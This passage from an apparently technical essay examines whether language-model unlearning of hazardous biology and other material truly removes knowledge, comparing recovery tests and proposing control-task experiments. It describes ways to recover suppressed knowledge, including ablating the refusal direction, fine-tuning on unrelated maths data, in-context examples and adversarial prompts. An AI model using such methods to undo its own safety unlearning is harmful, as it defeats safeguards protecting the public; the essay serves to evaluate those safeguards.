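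This budget may be looser than the 0.1% limit. On text that the original model might have written, a divergence of 0.01 means an average rise in loss of 0.01. If the loss starts near 2, that is a rise of about 0.5%, so the ordinary methods could have stayed within this budget and still exceeded the 0.1% limit. Abusive advice also differs from a fact about a virus because it reflects a harmful tendency. Sondej and Yang warned in 2025 that such tendencies often rely on representations common across ordinary text, which makes them harder to separate from everything else.

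### Six versions of Llama-3-8B

A small project in 2026 applied three recovery tests to six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned WMDP's biology material. Four were made with RMU, NPO, gradient difference and IDK-AP, a method that trains the model to reply that it doesn't know. The other two combined RMU or NPO with Wang and colleagues' invariance penalty. Before unlearning, the model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

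The researcher first asked whether the models knew the answers but refused to give them. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, replacing each activation h with

h − (h · r)r

removes it without any training. This is direction ablation. It worked cleanly only on RMU with the invariance penalty, where it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0%. Accuracy on the biology questions did not rise, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Refusal was therefore not what hid the knowledge in that model. The other five gave no clear answer. IDK-AP, for example, had already stopped refusing, and NPO's output was too incoherent to judge.

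The second test, which Arditi and Chughtai had devised for RMU, removed a different direction. To find it, the researcher ran the original and unlearned models on hazardous prompts and averaged the difference between their activations. RMU pushes activations on such text towards one fixed direction, so removing the average difference should remove much of the noise that RMU adds.

In the third test, the researcher fine-tuned each model on school maths problems from GSM8K. The table gives the scores on WMDP biology, and on MMLU before and after the maths training.

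| Unlearning method | Biology before | Best score after removing the direction | Biology after maths | MMLU before and after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 53.9% | 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| RMU with invariance penalty | 34.0% | 57.9% | 57.8% | 65.3% → 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 56.4% | 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| NPO with invariance penalty | 27.2% | no confirmed gain | 44.3% | 54.7% → 57.1% |
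| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 42.1% | 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | no confirmed gain | 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |

RMU is the clearest case of repair bringing knowledge back. Maths training raised the RMU model's biology score by 41.4 points, recovering 92% of what it had lost in unlearning. The maths problems contained no virology, and the model hadn't improved at academic questions in general, since its MMLU score fell by 3.3 points. Removing one direction had also recovered over half of the loss without any training. Both results suggest that RMU left the knowledge in the weights and obstructed access to it.

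After maths training, the model unlearned with gradient difference gained 27.7 points on biology and 29.8 on MMLU. Before that training it scored 24.9% on MMLU, about what guessing would give, so it could hardly answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Its low biology score may therefore have had little to do with lost biology knowledge. The maths training seems to have repaired its ability to answer such questions, so its score again reflected whatever biology knowledge remained.

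Some of that biology may have been harmless. The filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' comparison scored 41% on these questions, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%. A repaired model could therefore score well above 25% using ordinary biology and good guesses. Gradient difference's 54.1% is 8 points above the longest-option score, while RMU's is 23.5 points above it. These comparisons are rough because the filtered model has a different design, but they show why the same kind of gain can be stronger evidence for one model than for another.

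Maths training also undid more of RMU's unlearning than of NPO's. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' result on Zephyr-7B but not with Fan and colleagues' result on Qwen2.5-14B.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The model's score on the biology test can rise without its knowledge coming back. The test compares the probabilities of four options, so a small shift can make the correct one the most probable. To check, the researcher took questions on which removing the direction had changed the model's choice and had the model write out its answer.

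The written reasoning supported the correct answer in 40% of these cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with the invariance penalty. In most of the rest, the explanation contradicted the chosen option or made no sense, and in others the model chose correctly but wrote nothing to support its choice.

Even on questions that the two models had answered correctly all along, the reasoning was sound in only 63% and 60% of cases. The original model contradicted itself only about 7% of the time, so many of the contradictions must come from lasting damage to the models' ability to explain themselves. The figures of 40% and 47% therefore don't mean that more than half of the recovery was false. But they are still lower than 63% and 60%, so some of the gain in accuracy probably came from lucky shifts.

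The samples were small. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 30 answers, which would give the 40% a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way. A smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern, but the researcher knew which model had written each answer. The NPO versions wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they had recovered any usable knowledge.

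### Recovery without repair

Knowledge sometimes returns without any repair to the weights. Sondej and colleagues placed five other hazardous biology questions, with their answers, before each test question. This raised the score of an NPO version of Llama-3.1-8B from 13.9% to 51.1%, almost matching the original model's 51.7% with the same examples. The prompt must have helped the model get around whatever unlearning had disturbed. The RMU version's score rose much less, from 20.5% to 29.4%.

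Further damage may partly undo earlier damage. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) erased facts one at a time from three small models, using a method that calculates each fact's weight change directly. Erasing the location of the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B raised the loss on the correct answer from 0.05 to 8.91. Erasing a fact about the Colosseum then lowered it to 5.21, and erasing one about insulin lowered it to 4.85.

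The probability of each token of the correct answer rose from about 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 130, still far below what a model that had learned the fact would assign. A second model also partly recovered the fact, while the third had barely ever learned it. Each result comes from a single run, and the test covers only the correct answer, so wrong answers may have become more likely too. Even so, developers who edit an unlearned model after testing it shouldn't assume that the test result still holds.

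### Repairable and unrepairable damage

A simple model combines the two effects of damage. Let f be the fraction of the target facts still in the weights, and let s be the fraction of the shared machinery (such as grammar, common concepts and the ability to answer questions) that still works. If an answer needs both, the score above guessing is roughly proportional to s × f.

| Case | s and f after unlearning | s after fine-tuning on other facts | s × f before and after |
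|---|---|---|---|
| Slight damage, facts kept | 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 → 0.81 |
| Selective removal | 1.0 and 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Collapse, facts kept | 0.0 and 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00 → 0.05 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how damage can make relearning either strong or weak. In the first case, fine-tuning repairs the shared machinery, which makes the facts accessible again. In the last case, the facts are just as intact, but there is far too little fine-tuning to rebuild the machinery. The collapsed version of Yi-6B and the TRIAGE models that had changed everywhere may resemble the last case, though nobody knows how much knowledge they still held.

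Recovery therefore depends on whether the fine-tuning data can repair the damage, and the model's score beforehand is a poor predictor of that. The gradient difference model in the six-model project scored at chance on both tests, much like a collapsed model, yet fine-tuning on school maths problems restored much of its general ability. Two versions of Yi-6B also looked almost equally damaged before relearning, but only one recovered.

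The training data have to make the model use its damaged parts, which is presumably why questions in the right form helped Yoon and colleagues' models more than questions about the right people. The training also has to be long enough, and gentle enough not to do more harm than good. A failed repair therefore shows only that the particular data and training used couldn't repair the damage.

A model may also resist repair because it has become slow to learn anything. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, show how a defence against relearning can cause this. Such defences rehearse an attack during training. They apply a weight change Δ from simulated fine-tuning, then teach the model to keep the target suppressed. To protect other abilities, a defence can also penalise the distance between the model's predictions on retained data and those of a reference copy:

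KL(q ‖ p(θ + Δ)),

where θ is the weights of the defended model, p its predictions after the simulated fine-tuning and q the predictions of the copy. If the copy hasn't received Δ, the penalty treats everything the model learned from the fine-tuning as damage. Suppose the fine-tuning raises the probability of a correct, harmless answer from 0.6 to 0.8. The penalty then pulls it back towards 0.6, and the model learns to resist useful changes along with dangerous ones.

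Li, Tao and colleagues instead apply the same Δ to the copy, so that the penalty covers only the differences the defence introduces. In tests on TOFU and a second benchmark, this lowered recovery by about 30 points when they fine-tuned on part of the forget set and by 9.9 points when they used harmless data. Accuracy on new tasks was on average 3.5 points higher than for the undefended unlearned models. When the copy did not receive Δ, recovery stayed similarly low, but the models did worse on new tasks than the undefended ones. The two defences would therefore look about equally good in relearning tests alone, although the one without Δ on the copy made the model worse at learning in general.

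## Which experiments tell the three explanations apart?

Li, Tao and colleagues compared two defences that relearning tests alone could not tell apart, but a test on new tasks could. Testing other explanations takes other experiments, and the table shows the result to expect from each experiment if only one explanation applies.

| Test | Removal predicts | Retained knowledge predicts | Structural damage predicts |
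|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning the forget set, compared with a reference model | About the same number of steps | Fewer steps | More steps |
| Learning a control task | Normal speed | Normal speed | Slow learning |
| Retraining on some forgotten facts and testing held-out ones | No more recovery than in the reference model | Held-out facts return | Little recovery until something repairs the model |
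| Repair on general data before relearning | No effect on the forgotten facts | Facts return during the repair, or relearning speeds up | General ability returns, and learning speeds up on everything |
| Sweep of learning rates and budgets | Results follow the reference model's at every setting | Fast recovery at some settings, even if others show none | Slow learning at every setting, or further damage |
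| Recovery without training | Nothing beyond what the reference model can produce | Facts return | Nothing, or incoherent answers |
| Inspection of internal traces | No more trace of the target than in the reference model | A clear trace of the target | Large changes on unrelated text too |

The table has no column for training resistance because resistance can occur whether the knowledge was removed or retained. It slows relearning of the forget set but not learning of the control task.

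### Why no single row decides

Relearning speed alone can mislead, because retained knowledge speeds up relearning and damage slows it, so the two effects can cancel out. If the model learns a control task at normal speed, general damage is unlikely, but the knowledge could have been either removed or retained.

A successful attempt to recover unlearned material is much more informative than a failed one. For example, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* tried four ways to recover material, without training, from a version of Yi-6B that had unlearned it through gradient ascent: rounding the weights to 4 bits, using two kinds of adversarial prompt, and putting helpful examples in the prompt. None of these reversed the forgetting, but fine-tuning did. A tester who had stopped after the first four attempts would have had four misleading results in favour of removal.

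A tester who asks only direct questions may underestimate what a model has kept. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) took models unlearned in several ways and applied three recovery methods that add no new knowledge. With five of the unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, questions that required combining several facts often recovered more than direct questions did.

Repairing a model with general data has the same weakness as other recovery tests, which is that a failure to recover is inconclusive. Of the six versions of Llama-3-8B, the one trained to reply that it didn't know recovered very little after maths training, but it may have needed different data. A sweep of learning rates can show that a flat relearning curve came from the training settings, as it did for TAR. It can't show that the knowledge was still there, because a model that never had it would also learn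 faster at a suitable rate.

Internal traces of a fact can be measured even when the model doesn't give the answer. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model new facts one after another and found that it could no longer use some of them to answer any test question. When those facts had been taught through repeated statements, a sentence stating the fact still kept about 69% of the rise in log-probability it had gained from the teaching. That is a substantial trace, though some of it may reflect familiarity with the sentence's wording.

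Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked for such traces in 398 published models that had unlearned TOFU authors. They translated the activations in each model's middle and later layers into words, and checked whether any part of a forgotten author's name was among the ten strongest. They counted only questions for which the model did not give the name in its answer. If A is the share of these questions on which the name appeared internally, their score is

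(Aᵤ − A_ref) / (A₀ − A_ref),

where u is the unlearned model, ref is a model trained without those authors and 0 is the original model. A score of 0 means no more trace than in the reference model, and 1 means as much as in the original. The median was 0.69, and 85% of the models showed more of a trace than the reference model did.

Models with higher scores tended to need fewer steps to recover (a rank correlation of −0.70). But the score did no better than chance at predicting which facts would come back. It also became misleading when Song and colleagues trained models to lower it. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, while the share of forgotten facts that relearning brought back rose from 28% to 39%. A developer who trains a model to pass an internal test can't use that test as evidence that the knowledge is gone.

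Even a real trace of earlier learning needs a careful comparison. In Plantinga and colleagues' speech models, those trained on German before French kept a trace of 8.3% in their early layers, where 0 is the similarity expected between models of different languages. Models trained on English before French scored 6.3%, although they had never been trained on German. Without the English-first models, it would have been easy to mistake the whole 8.3% for a memory of German.

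### Comparing the target with a control task

Relearning against a reference model and learning a control task are much more useful together. The control task measures how much the model's learning has slowed in general, so we can check whether it relearns the forget set faster or slower than we would expect from that slowdown alone.

A suitable control task is a set of new invented facts in the same format as the forget set. For a model that has unlearned ten TOFU authors, it could be ten more invented authors, with the same kinds of questions about their names, birthplaces and books. The tester counts the steps that the unlearned model and the reference model each need to reach the same threshold on both sets, and calculates

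target slowdown = T_u(forget) / T_ref(forget),

control slowdown = T_u(control) / T_ref(control),

R = target slowdown / control slowdown.

R is below 1 when the model learns the forgotten material faster than we would expect from its general learning speed, and above 1 when it learns the material more slowly.

Suppose the reference model needs 400 steps on each set. The table shows five possible unlearned models. All the step counts are invented for illustration.

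| Model | Steps on forget set | Steps on control task | Target slowdown | Control slowdown | R | Simplest interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Removal without damage |
| 2 | 40 | 400 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | Retained knowledge |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Damage, with no sign of retained knowledge |
| 4 | 600 | 1,200 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | Damage and retained knowledge |
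| 5 | 1,200 | 400 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Resistance specific to the target |

Model 4 would look very secure in an ordinary relearning test. It needs 600 steps to relearn the forget set, 200 more than a model that never had the knowledge, so its savings are −0.5. But it needs 1,200 steps to learn new facts of the same kind. If it had lost the target knowledge, relearning the forget set should also have taken about 1,200 steps. It took half as many, so something from the model's earlier training was still helping.

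Models 3 and 5 relearn the forget set at the same rate, and only the control task distinguishes them. Model 3 learns everything three times more slowly than the reference model. Model 5 learns new facts at the normal rate and is slow only on the forget set. Removal can't explain model 5's result, because a model with no knowledge of the forget set should learn it at least as fast as the reference model, which needed 400 steps. Unlearning must have left something in model 5 that slows learning of the forget set specifically, and the original knowledge may or may not still be there.

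The reason for dividing one slowdown by the other becomes clearer if we separate the effects. Let d be the factor by which damage multiplies the steps for any task, q the extra factor for resistance specific to the target, and s the fraction of steps saved by retained knowledge. Then

T_u(forget) = d · q · (1 − s) · T_ref(forget) and T_u(control) = d · T_ref(control),

which gives R = q(1 − s). The damage cancels out. For Model 4, if there is no targeted resistance, q is 1 and s is 0.5.

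But R depends on both q and s, so their effects can offset each other. If Model 1 had kept enough knowledge to halve the relearning steps (s = 0.5) but also had resistance that doubled them (q = 2), R would still be 1. A tester would still need to check whether held-out facts return before concluding that the model's knowledge was gone.

One way to estimate q is to run the same unlearning procedure on the reference model. That model never had the facts, so any slowdown must be a side effect of the procedure. Suppose the treated reference model matches Model 5, learning the control task in 400 steps and the forget set in 1,200. Model 5's resistance would then be entirely a side effect, with no sign of retained knowledge. If the treated reference model instead took 2,400 steps to learn the forget set, twice as many as Model 5, then Model 5 probably kept some of the knowledge. This comparison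 is imperfect because unlearning may do different damage to a model that already assigns the correct answers low probability.

### Checking the assumptions

The calculation assumes that damage slows both tasks equally, which would be false if the damage were concentrated near the target. When Ataee and Triantafillou applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, it disturbed the model on text from neighbouring fields but not on Wikipedia text. A tester working with hazardous biology could therefore use two control tasks, one about invented harmless microbes and one about invented authors. If the model needs 1,200 steps to learn the microbe task and 400 to learn the author task, the damage is local, and the microbe task is the better comparison for the forget set.

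The format of the control task also matters. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning TOFU authors disturbed the stock phrases in the answers more than the names. A control task about new authors that uses the same stock phrases would expose this damage, but one in a different format might not. If the model learns new facts slowly only in the familiar format, much of the slowdown probably comes from the disturbed phrases.

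Damage may also add a fixed number of steps instead of multiplying the number needed. Suppose a damaged model needs 800 steps of repair before it can learn anything, and then learns at the normal rate. Like Model 4, it would need 1,200 steps for a control task that takes the reference model 400. If it had kept enough knowledge to halve the steps needed after repair on the forget set, it would need 800 + 200 = 1,000 steps there. R would be 0.83, which greatly understates how much knowledge it had kept.

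A smaller control task can distinguish damage that slows learning proportionally from damage that adds a fixed delay. If the reference model learns the task in 200 steps, a model with a threefold slowdown should need 600 steps, while one with a fixed delay of 800 steps should need 1,000.

The two sets should also be equally difficult. R adjusts for a difference in difficulty if damage multiplies the number of steps, but not if it adds a fixed delay. Suppose the reference model takes 100 steps to learn the forget set and 400 to learn the control task, and the unlearned model has no retained knowledge but damage delays it by 300 steps on both. It would need 400 and 700 steps, so R would be 2.3, and the tester would wrongly infer targeted resistance.

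*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) offers a good way to match difficulty. Zhou invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", with eight possible answers for each type of fact. Before teaching them, Zhou discarded the 12.6% for which the language model already ranked the chosen answer first. That is almost exactly the 1 in 8 expected by chance, so the facts were probably new to the model.

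Zhou then trained models with different histories. In one history, the model learned that Myrorak's element is zoridium. In the matched history, it saw Myrorak in another fact and zoridium in a fact about something else, but never the two together. Each fact was taught in some runs and split up this way in others, so easy facts couldn't favour either history.

A developer could adapt this design to unlearning. It could invent 400 facts, split them at random into two halves, teach the model one half and make it unlearn them, then use the other half as the control task. In a second run, the halves would swap roles. Random assignment makes the two sets equally difficult on average, so T_ref(forget) and T_ref(control) should be about the same and cancel out. R then becomes simply

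T_u(forget) / T_u(control),

and the developer doesn't need a reference model at all. For Model 4, this gives 600/1,200, or 0.5, as before.

The answers to the invented control facts should also be about as easy to guess as those in the real forget set. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned on new facts learned them faster when the subject gave a clue to the answer, as a type of product does to its type of manufacturer. Control facts with many such clues would make a damaged model look healthier than it is.

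The same work gives a reason to run the control task on a separate copy of the model, since the control task may revive or suppress some of the target facts before relearning begins. In some settings, fine-tuning on new facts first hid old facts and later restored them, without any practice on the old ones. When the new facts contained clues to their own answers, the old facts stayed hidden. Yoon and colleagues also restored names of forgotten authors by training on other authors in the same format. With a separate copy, the tester can check the forgotten facts throughout the control run and so test for recovery with little extra work.

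The threshold should require the same kind of answer on both sets, such as the exact name for 80% of the questions. Starting scores also matter, because a model that still answers 20% of the forgotten questions starts ahead even if training improves both sets at the same rate. It would be best to use only forgotten questions that the model can no longer answer, although this may select the most thoroughly removed facts. Zhou instead measures how much the score on each fact improves from its starting point, then checks separately whether the difference in starting points could explain the result.

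The choice of learning rate should also not favour one model over another. A tester could try several rates for each model and task, then use the lowest number of steps among the runs that leave the model working.

Random variation is a bigger problem for R than for a single learning curve because R combines four step counts. If each count varies independently by about 10% from run to run, R varies by about 20%, so a true R of 1 could easily come out between 0.68 and 1.48. Averaging seven runs of each kind would narrow this range to about 0.86 to 1.16, which is barely enough to detect a head start like the 14% that Plantinga and colleagues found.

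Zhou planned to treat models with different histories as behaving alike if the distance between their output probabilities was below 0.03. But two models with the same history and different random seeds were 0.040 apart on average, so even they would have failed this test. To show that an unlearned model matches a reference model, researchers first need to measure how much two reference models differ.

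### Studies that have used some of these controls

Zhou's experiment comes close to the full comparison, though the forgetting came from ordinary training instead of an unlearning method. After teaching the invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Zhou trained it on about 3,000 others without any reminders, then retaught the original facts separately. To measure progress, Zhou used the log-odds

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

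where p is the share of probability that the correct answer receives among the eight possible ones. Over the first 16 steps, L rose by an average of 0.177 more for facts the model had once learned than for the matched facts. The advantage appeared with all three random seeds.

Relearning a fact took about 0.69 fewer steps than learning a completely new one, which took just under four. That is a saving of about 18%, or an R of roughly 0.8. The effect is small, and the forgetting was only partial. Before relearning, L was still about 0.4 higher for the learned facts, so the odds of the correct answer were about one and a half times as high. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this difference, but the adjustment partly relies on extrapolating to facts with no difference.

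Zhou also trained some models on a wrong answer to the same question, for example that Myrorak's element is queltrium. Although these models had practised answering the question, they later took about 5% more steps than the matched models to learn the correct answer. Unlearning methods that train on wrong answers could similarly leave a competing answer in the model and slow relearning slightly without removing anything, but a 5% effect would not explain a model like Model 5.

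In another attempt, Zhou trained the models on wrong answers at a high learning rate to make them forget more deeply. This almost eliminated the gap between learned and matched facts, but perplexity rose to about 1,900. Zhou rejected the result because the models had stopped working, so any savings would have been meaningless.

The best evidence from language models that have unlearned something comes from Li, Tao and colleagues, who measured relearning and new learning in the same models. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had unlearned 40 questions and answers from TOFU. The forget score measures how much of the original wording the model reproduces. To measure relearning, they trained the model on a tenth of the forget set and tested it on the rest. To measure new learning, they trained it to sort news stories by topic.

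| Model | Forget score before relearning | Forget score after relearning | Accuracy on news task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not reported | not applicable | 86.7% |
| RMU | 14.0 | 88.0 | 79.7% |
| Gradient difference | 19.3 | 45.4 | 82.0% |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.2 | 83.5% |
| Gradient difference with defence, reference copy not updated | 18.6 | 23.9 | 78.9% |
| Gradient difference with defence, reference copy updated | 18.5 | 25.0 | 85.2% |

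RMU did worse on the news task than the other two ordinary methods but relearned the forgotten material best. Like Model 4, it learned more slowly in general and showed clear signs of retained knowledge, but its damage was far too mild to hide the recovery. NPO relearned almost none of the forgotten material, yet it learned the news task to within about three points of the original model, so general damage is unlikely to explain its result. The knowledge may have been removed, or the model may resist relearning that material specifically. This experiment can't tell which, because a tenth of this forget set is only about four questions and there was no reference model.

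The two defended models scored within a point of each other at the start of the news task and more than six points apart at the end, so the difference arose during training. Li, Tao and colleagues also measured the forget score throughout this training, and it rose by 2.9 points for ordinary gradient difference, 0.9 for the defence with the updated copy and 0.3 for the other defence, which had learned the news task worst.

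The news result is slightly biased towards the updated defence, because Li, Tao and colleagues used short trials on other news stories to choose which version of the model to release. On three tasks they had not used for this choice, the defence's advantage over ordinary gradient difference was between 0.9 and 1.3 points, compared with 3.1 on news. Sorting news also differs from recalling facts about authors in format and difficulty. We can't calculate R from these results because they are final scores on different tasks rather than counts of steps to a matched threshold.

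Like Mandal and Gottwald, Song and colleagues had a reference model but no control task. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on questions about other forgotten authors. They counted a fact as recovered if the overlap between the model's answer and the correct wording rose to at least half of the original model's overlap. They gave the reference model the same training and subtracted its recovery rate from the unlearned model's. This accounts for anything the fine-tuning could teach, but not for damage to the unlearned model.

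Some of their results leave damage as a possible explanation. Relearning recovered nothing in a group of RMU models that a separate internal test had identified as deeply unlearned, but the paper gives no general usefulness score for them. A similar group made with gradient difference recovered only 2.5% of the facts and had a usefulness score of 0.56, while a less deeply unlearned gradient difference group recovered 80% and scored 0.44. The gradient difference models that resisted relearning were also the more useful ones, which counts against damage, although a usefulness score doesn't measure how quickly a model can learn.

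Slow recovery can also mix different causes in image generators. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) took versions of Stable Diffusion that had unlearned nudity and fine-tuned them on a few nude images. They used prompts that had always led the original model to produce nudity, and counted how often a detector found it. They repeated the test with adversarial prompts designed to elicit nudity. The last column gives the FID of ordinary images (lower is better), which was 17 for the original model.

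| Unlearning method | Ordinary prompts, before → after relearning | Adversarial prompts, before → after relearning | FID, before → after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% → 68% | 73% → 92% | 18 → 23 |
| MACE | 9% → 25% | 69% → 79% | 18 → 23 |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 7% | 2% → 47% | 233 → 59 |
| SHS | 0% → 0% | 6% → 9% | 129 → 118 |

Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, which a model quickly reverses, from long-term forgetting, which is harder to reverse. They associate slow recovery with deeper changes to what the model represents. But the two methods with the slowest recovery, EraseDiff and SHS, had also badly damaged the model's ordinary images. EraseDiff's images improved greatly during relearning, and adversarial prompts then succeeded much more often. Damage may explain much of its earlier resistance to those prompts, although the images used for relearning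 could also have restored some of the lost knowledge. SHS's model remained badly damaged, so its lack of recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed.

MACE is more revealing because its ordinary images were almost as good as the original model's. Before any relearning, adversarial prompts produced nudity in 69% of cases, so much of the concept was probably still in the model. A reference model would be needed to tell how much such prompts can draw from other knowledge. A tester who looked only at image quality and the slow recovery with ordinary prompts might have concluded that the concept had been removed without damage.

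No published study seems to have calculated R for an unlearned language model using both a reference model and a matched control task. The parts of this experiment exist separately, and for invented facts the whole experiment should take little more work than an ordinary relearning test.

### An order of tests

It makes sense to start with the easiest tests, since some of them can settle the question. Before doing any training, the hypothetical safety team, whose model rose from 30% to 33% on hazardous biology, could read the model's written answers, test the model on general subjects and neighbouring areas of biology, round its weights to 4 bits, and put a few related questions and answers in the prompt. If the hazardous knowledge comes back, and the prompts couldn't have supplied it, the knowledge was hidden and the team shouldn't release the weights. If the model writes nonsense, the three-point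 rise means very little.

The control task should come next. It doesn't require a retrained reference model, because newly invented facts are new to the original model too. The team can train copies of the original and unlearned models on the same invented facts and compare how many steps each needs. If the original needs 400 steps and the unlearned model needs 1,200, the team has good evidence of damage before running more demanding experiments. During training, the team can also check whether the hazardous biology score rises.

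If the model learns at a normal speed, the team can move on to held-out facts and a sweep of learning rates. With five rates and three random seeds, as in Rosati and colleagues' tests, relearning takes 15 runs. Repeating the control task in both models at the same settings takes another 30. At 510 steps each, the 45 runs total about 23,000 steps, a little over twice the longest single run in *Deep Ignorance*. The sweep should include several kinds of data, since one unsuitable dataset could make every curve flat. It should also include a model with deliberately hidden knowledge, as in Deeb and Roger's test with frozen layers, to check that the method can find it.

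If the model was slow to learn the control task, the team should repair it before running this sweep. They could train it on general text until its scores and its learning speed on a fresh set of control facts are close to the original model's, then repeat the tests on held-out facts. If the model never recovers its normal speed, the team can report that it is damaged but not that its biology knowledge has been removed.

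Planting invented facts takes more work, because the team has to teach them to a copy of the original model and run the whole unlearning procedure again. But the team can then estimate R without a reference model. An R well below 1 would mean that the procedure leaves knowledge behind even under these artificial conditions. An R near 1 would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the procedure also works on biology the model learned from thousands of documents.

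Training a reference model that never saw the real target is usually the most expensive step, so it belongs last. It is worth considering only if the unlearned model still works, learns new facts normally, and the cheaper tests have recovered none of the target knowledge. If the model has already failed one of these checks, the team would learn more by changing the unlearning method. If retraining costs too much, the team could use a substitute, such as the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*. Inspecting internal traces also becomes more useful at this stage, because the reference model shows how much apparent trace to expect from ordinary biology knowledge alone.
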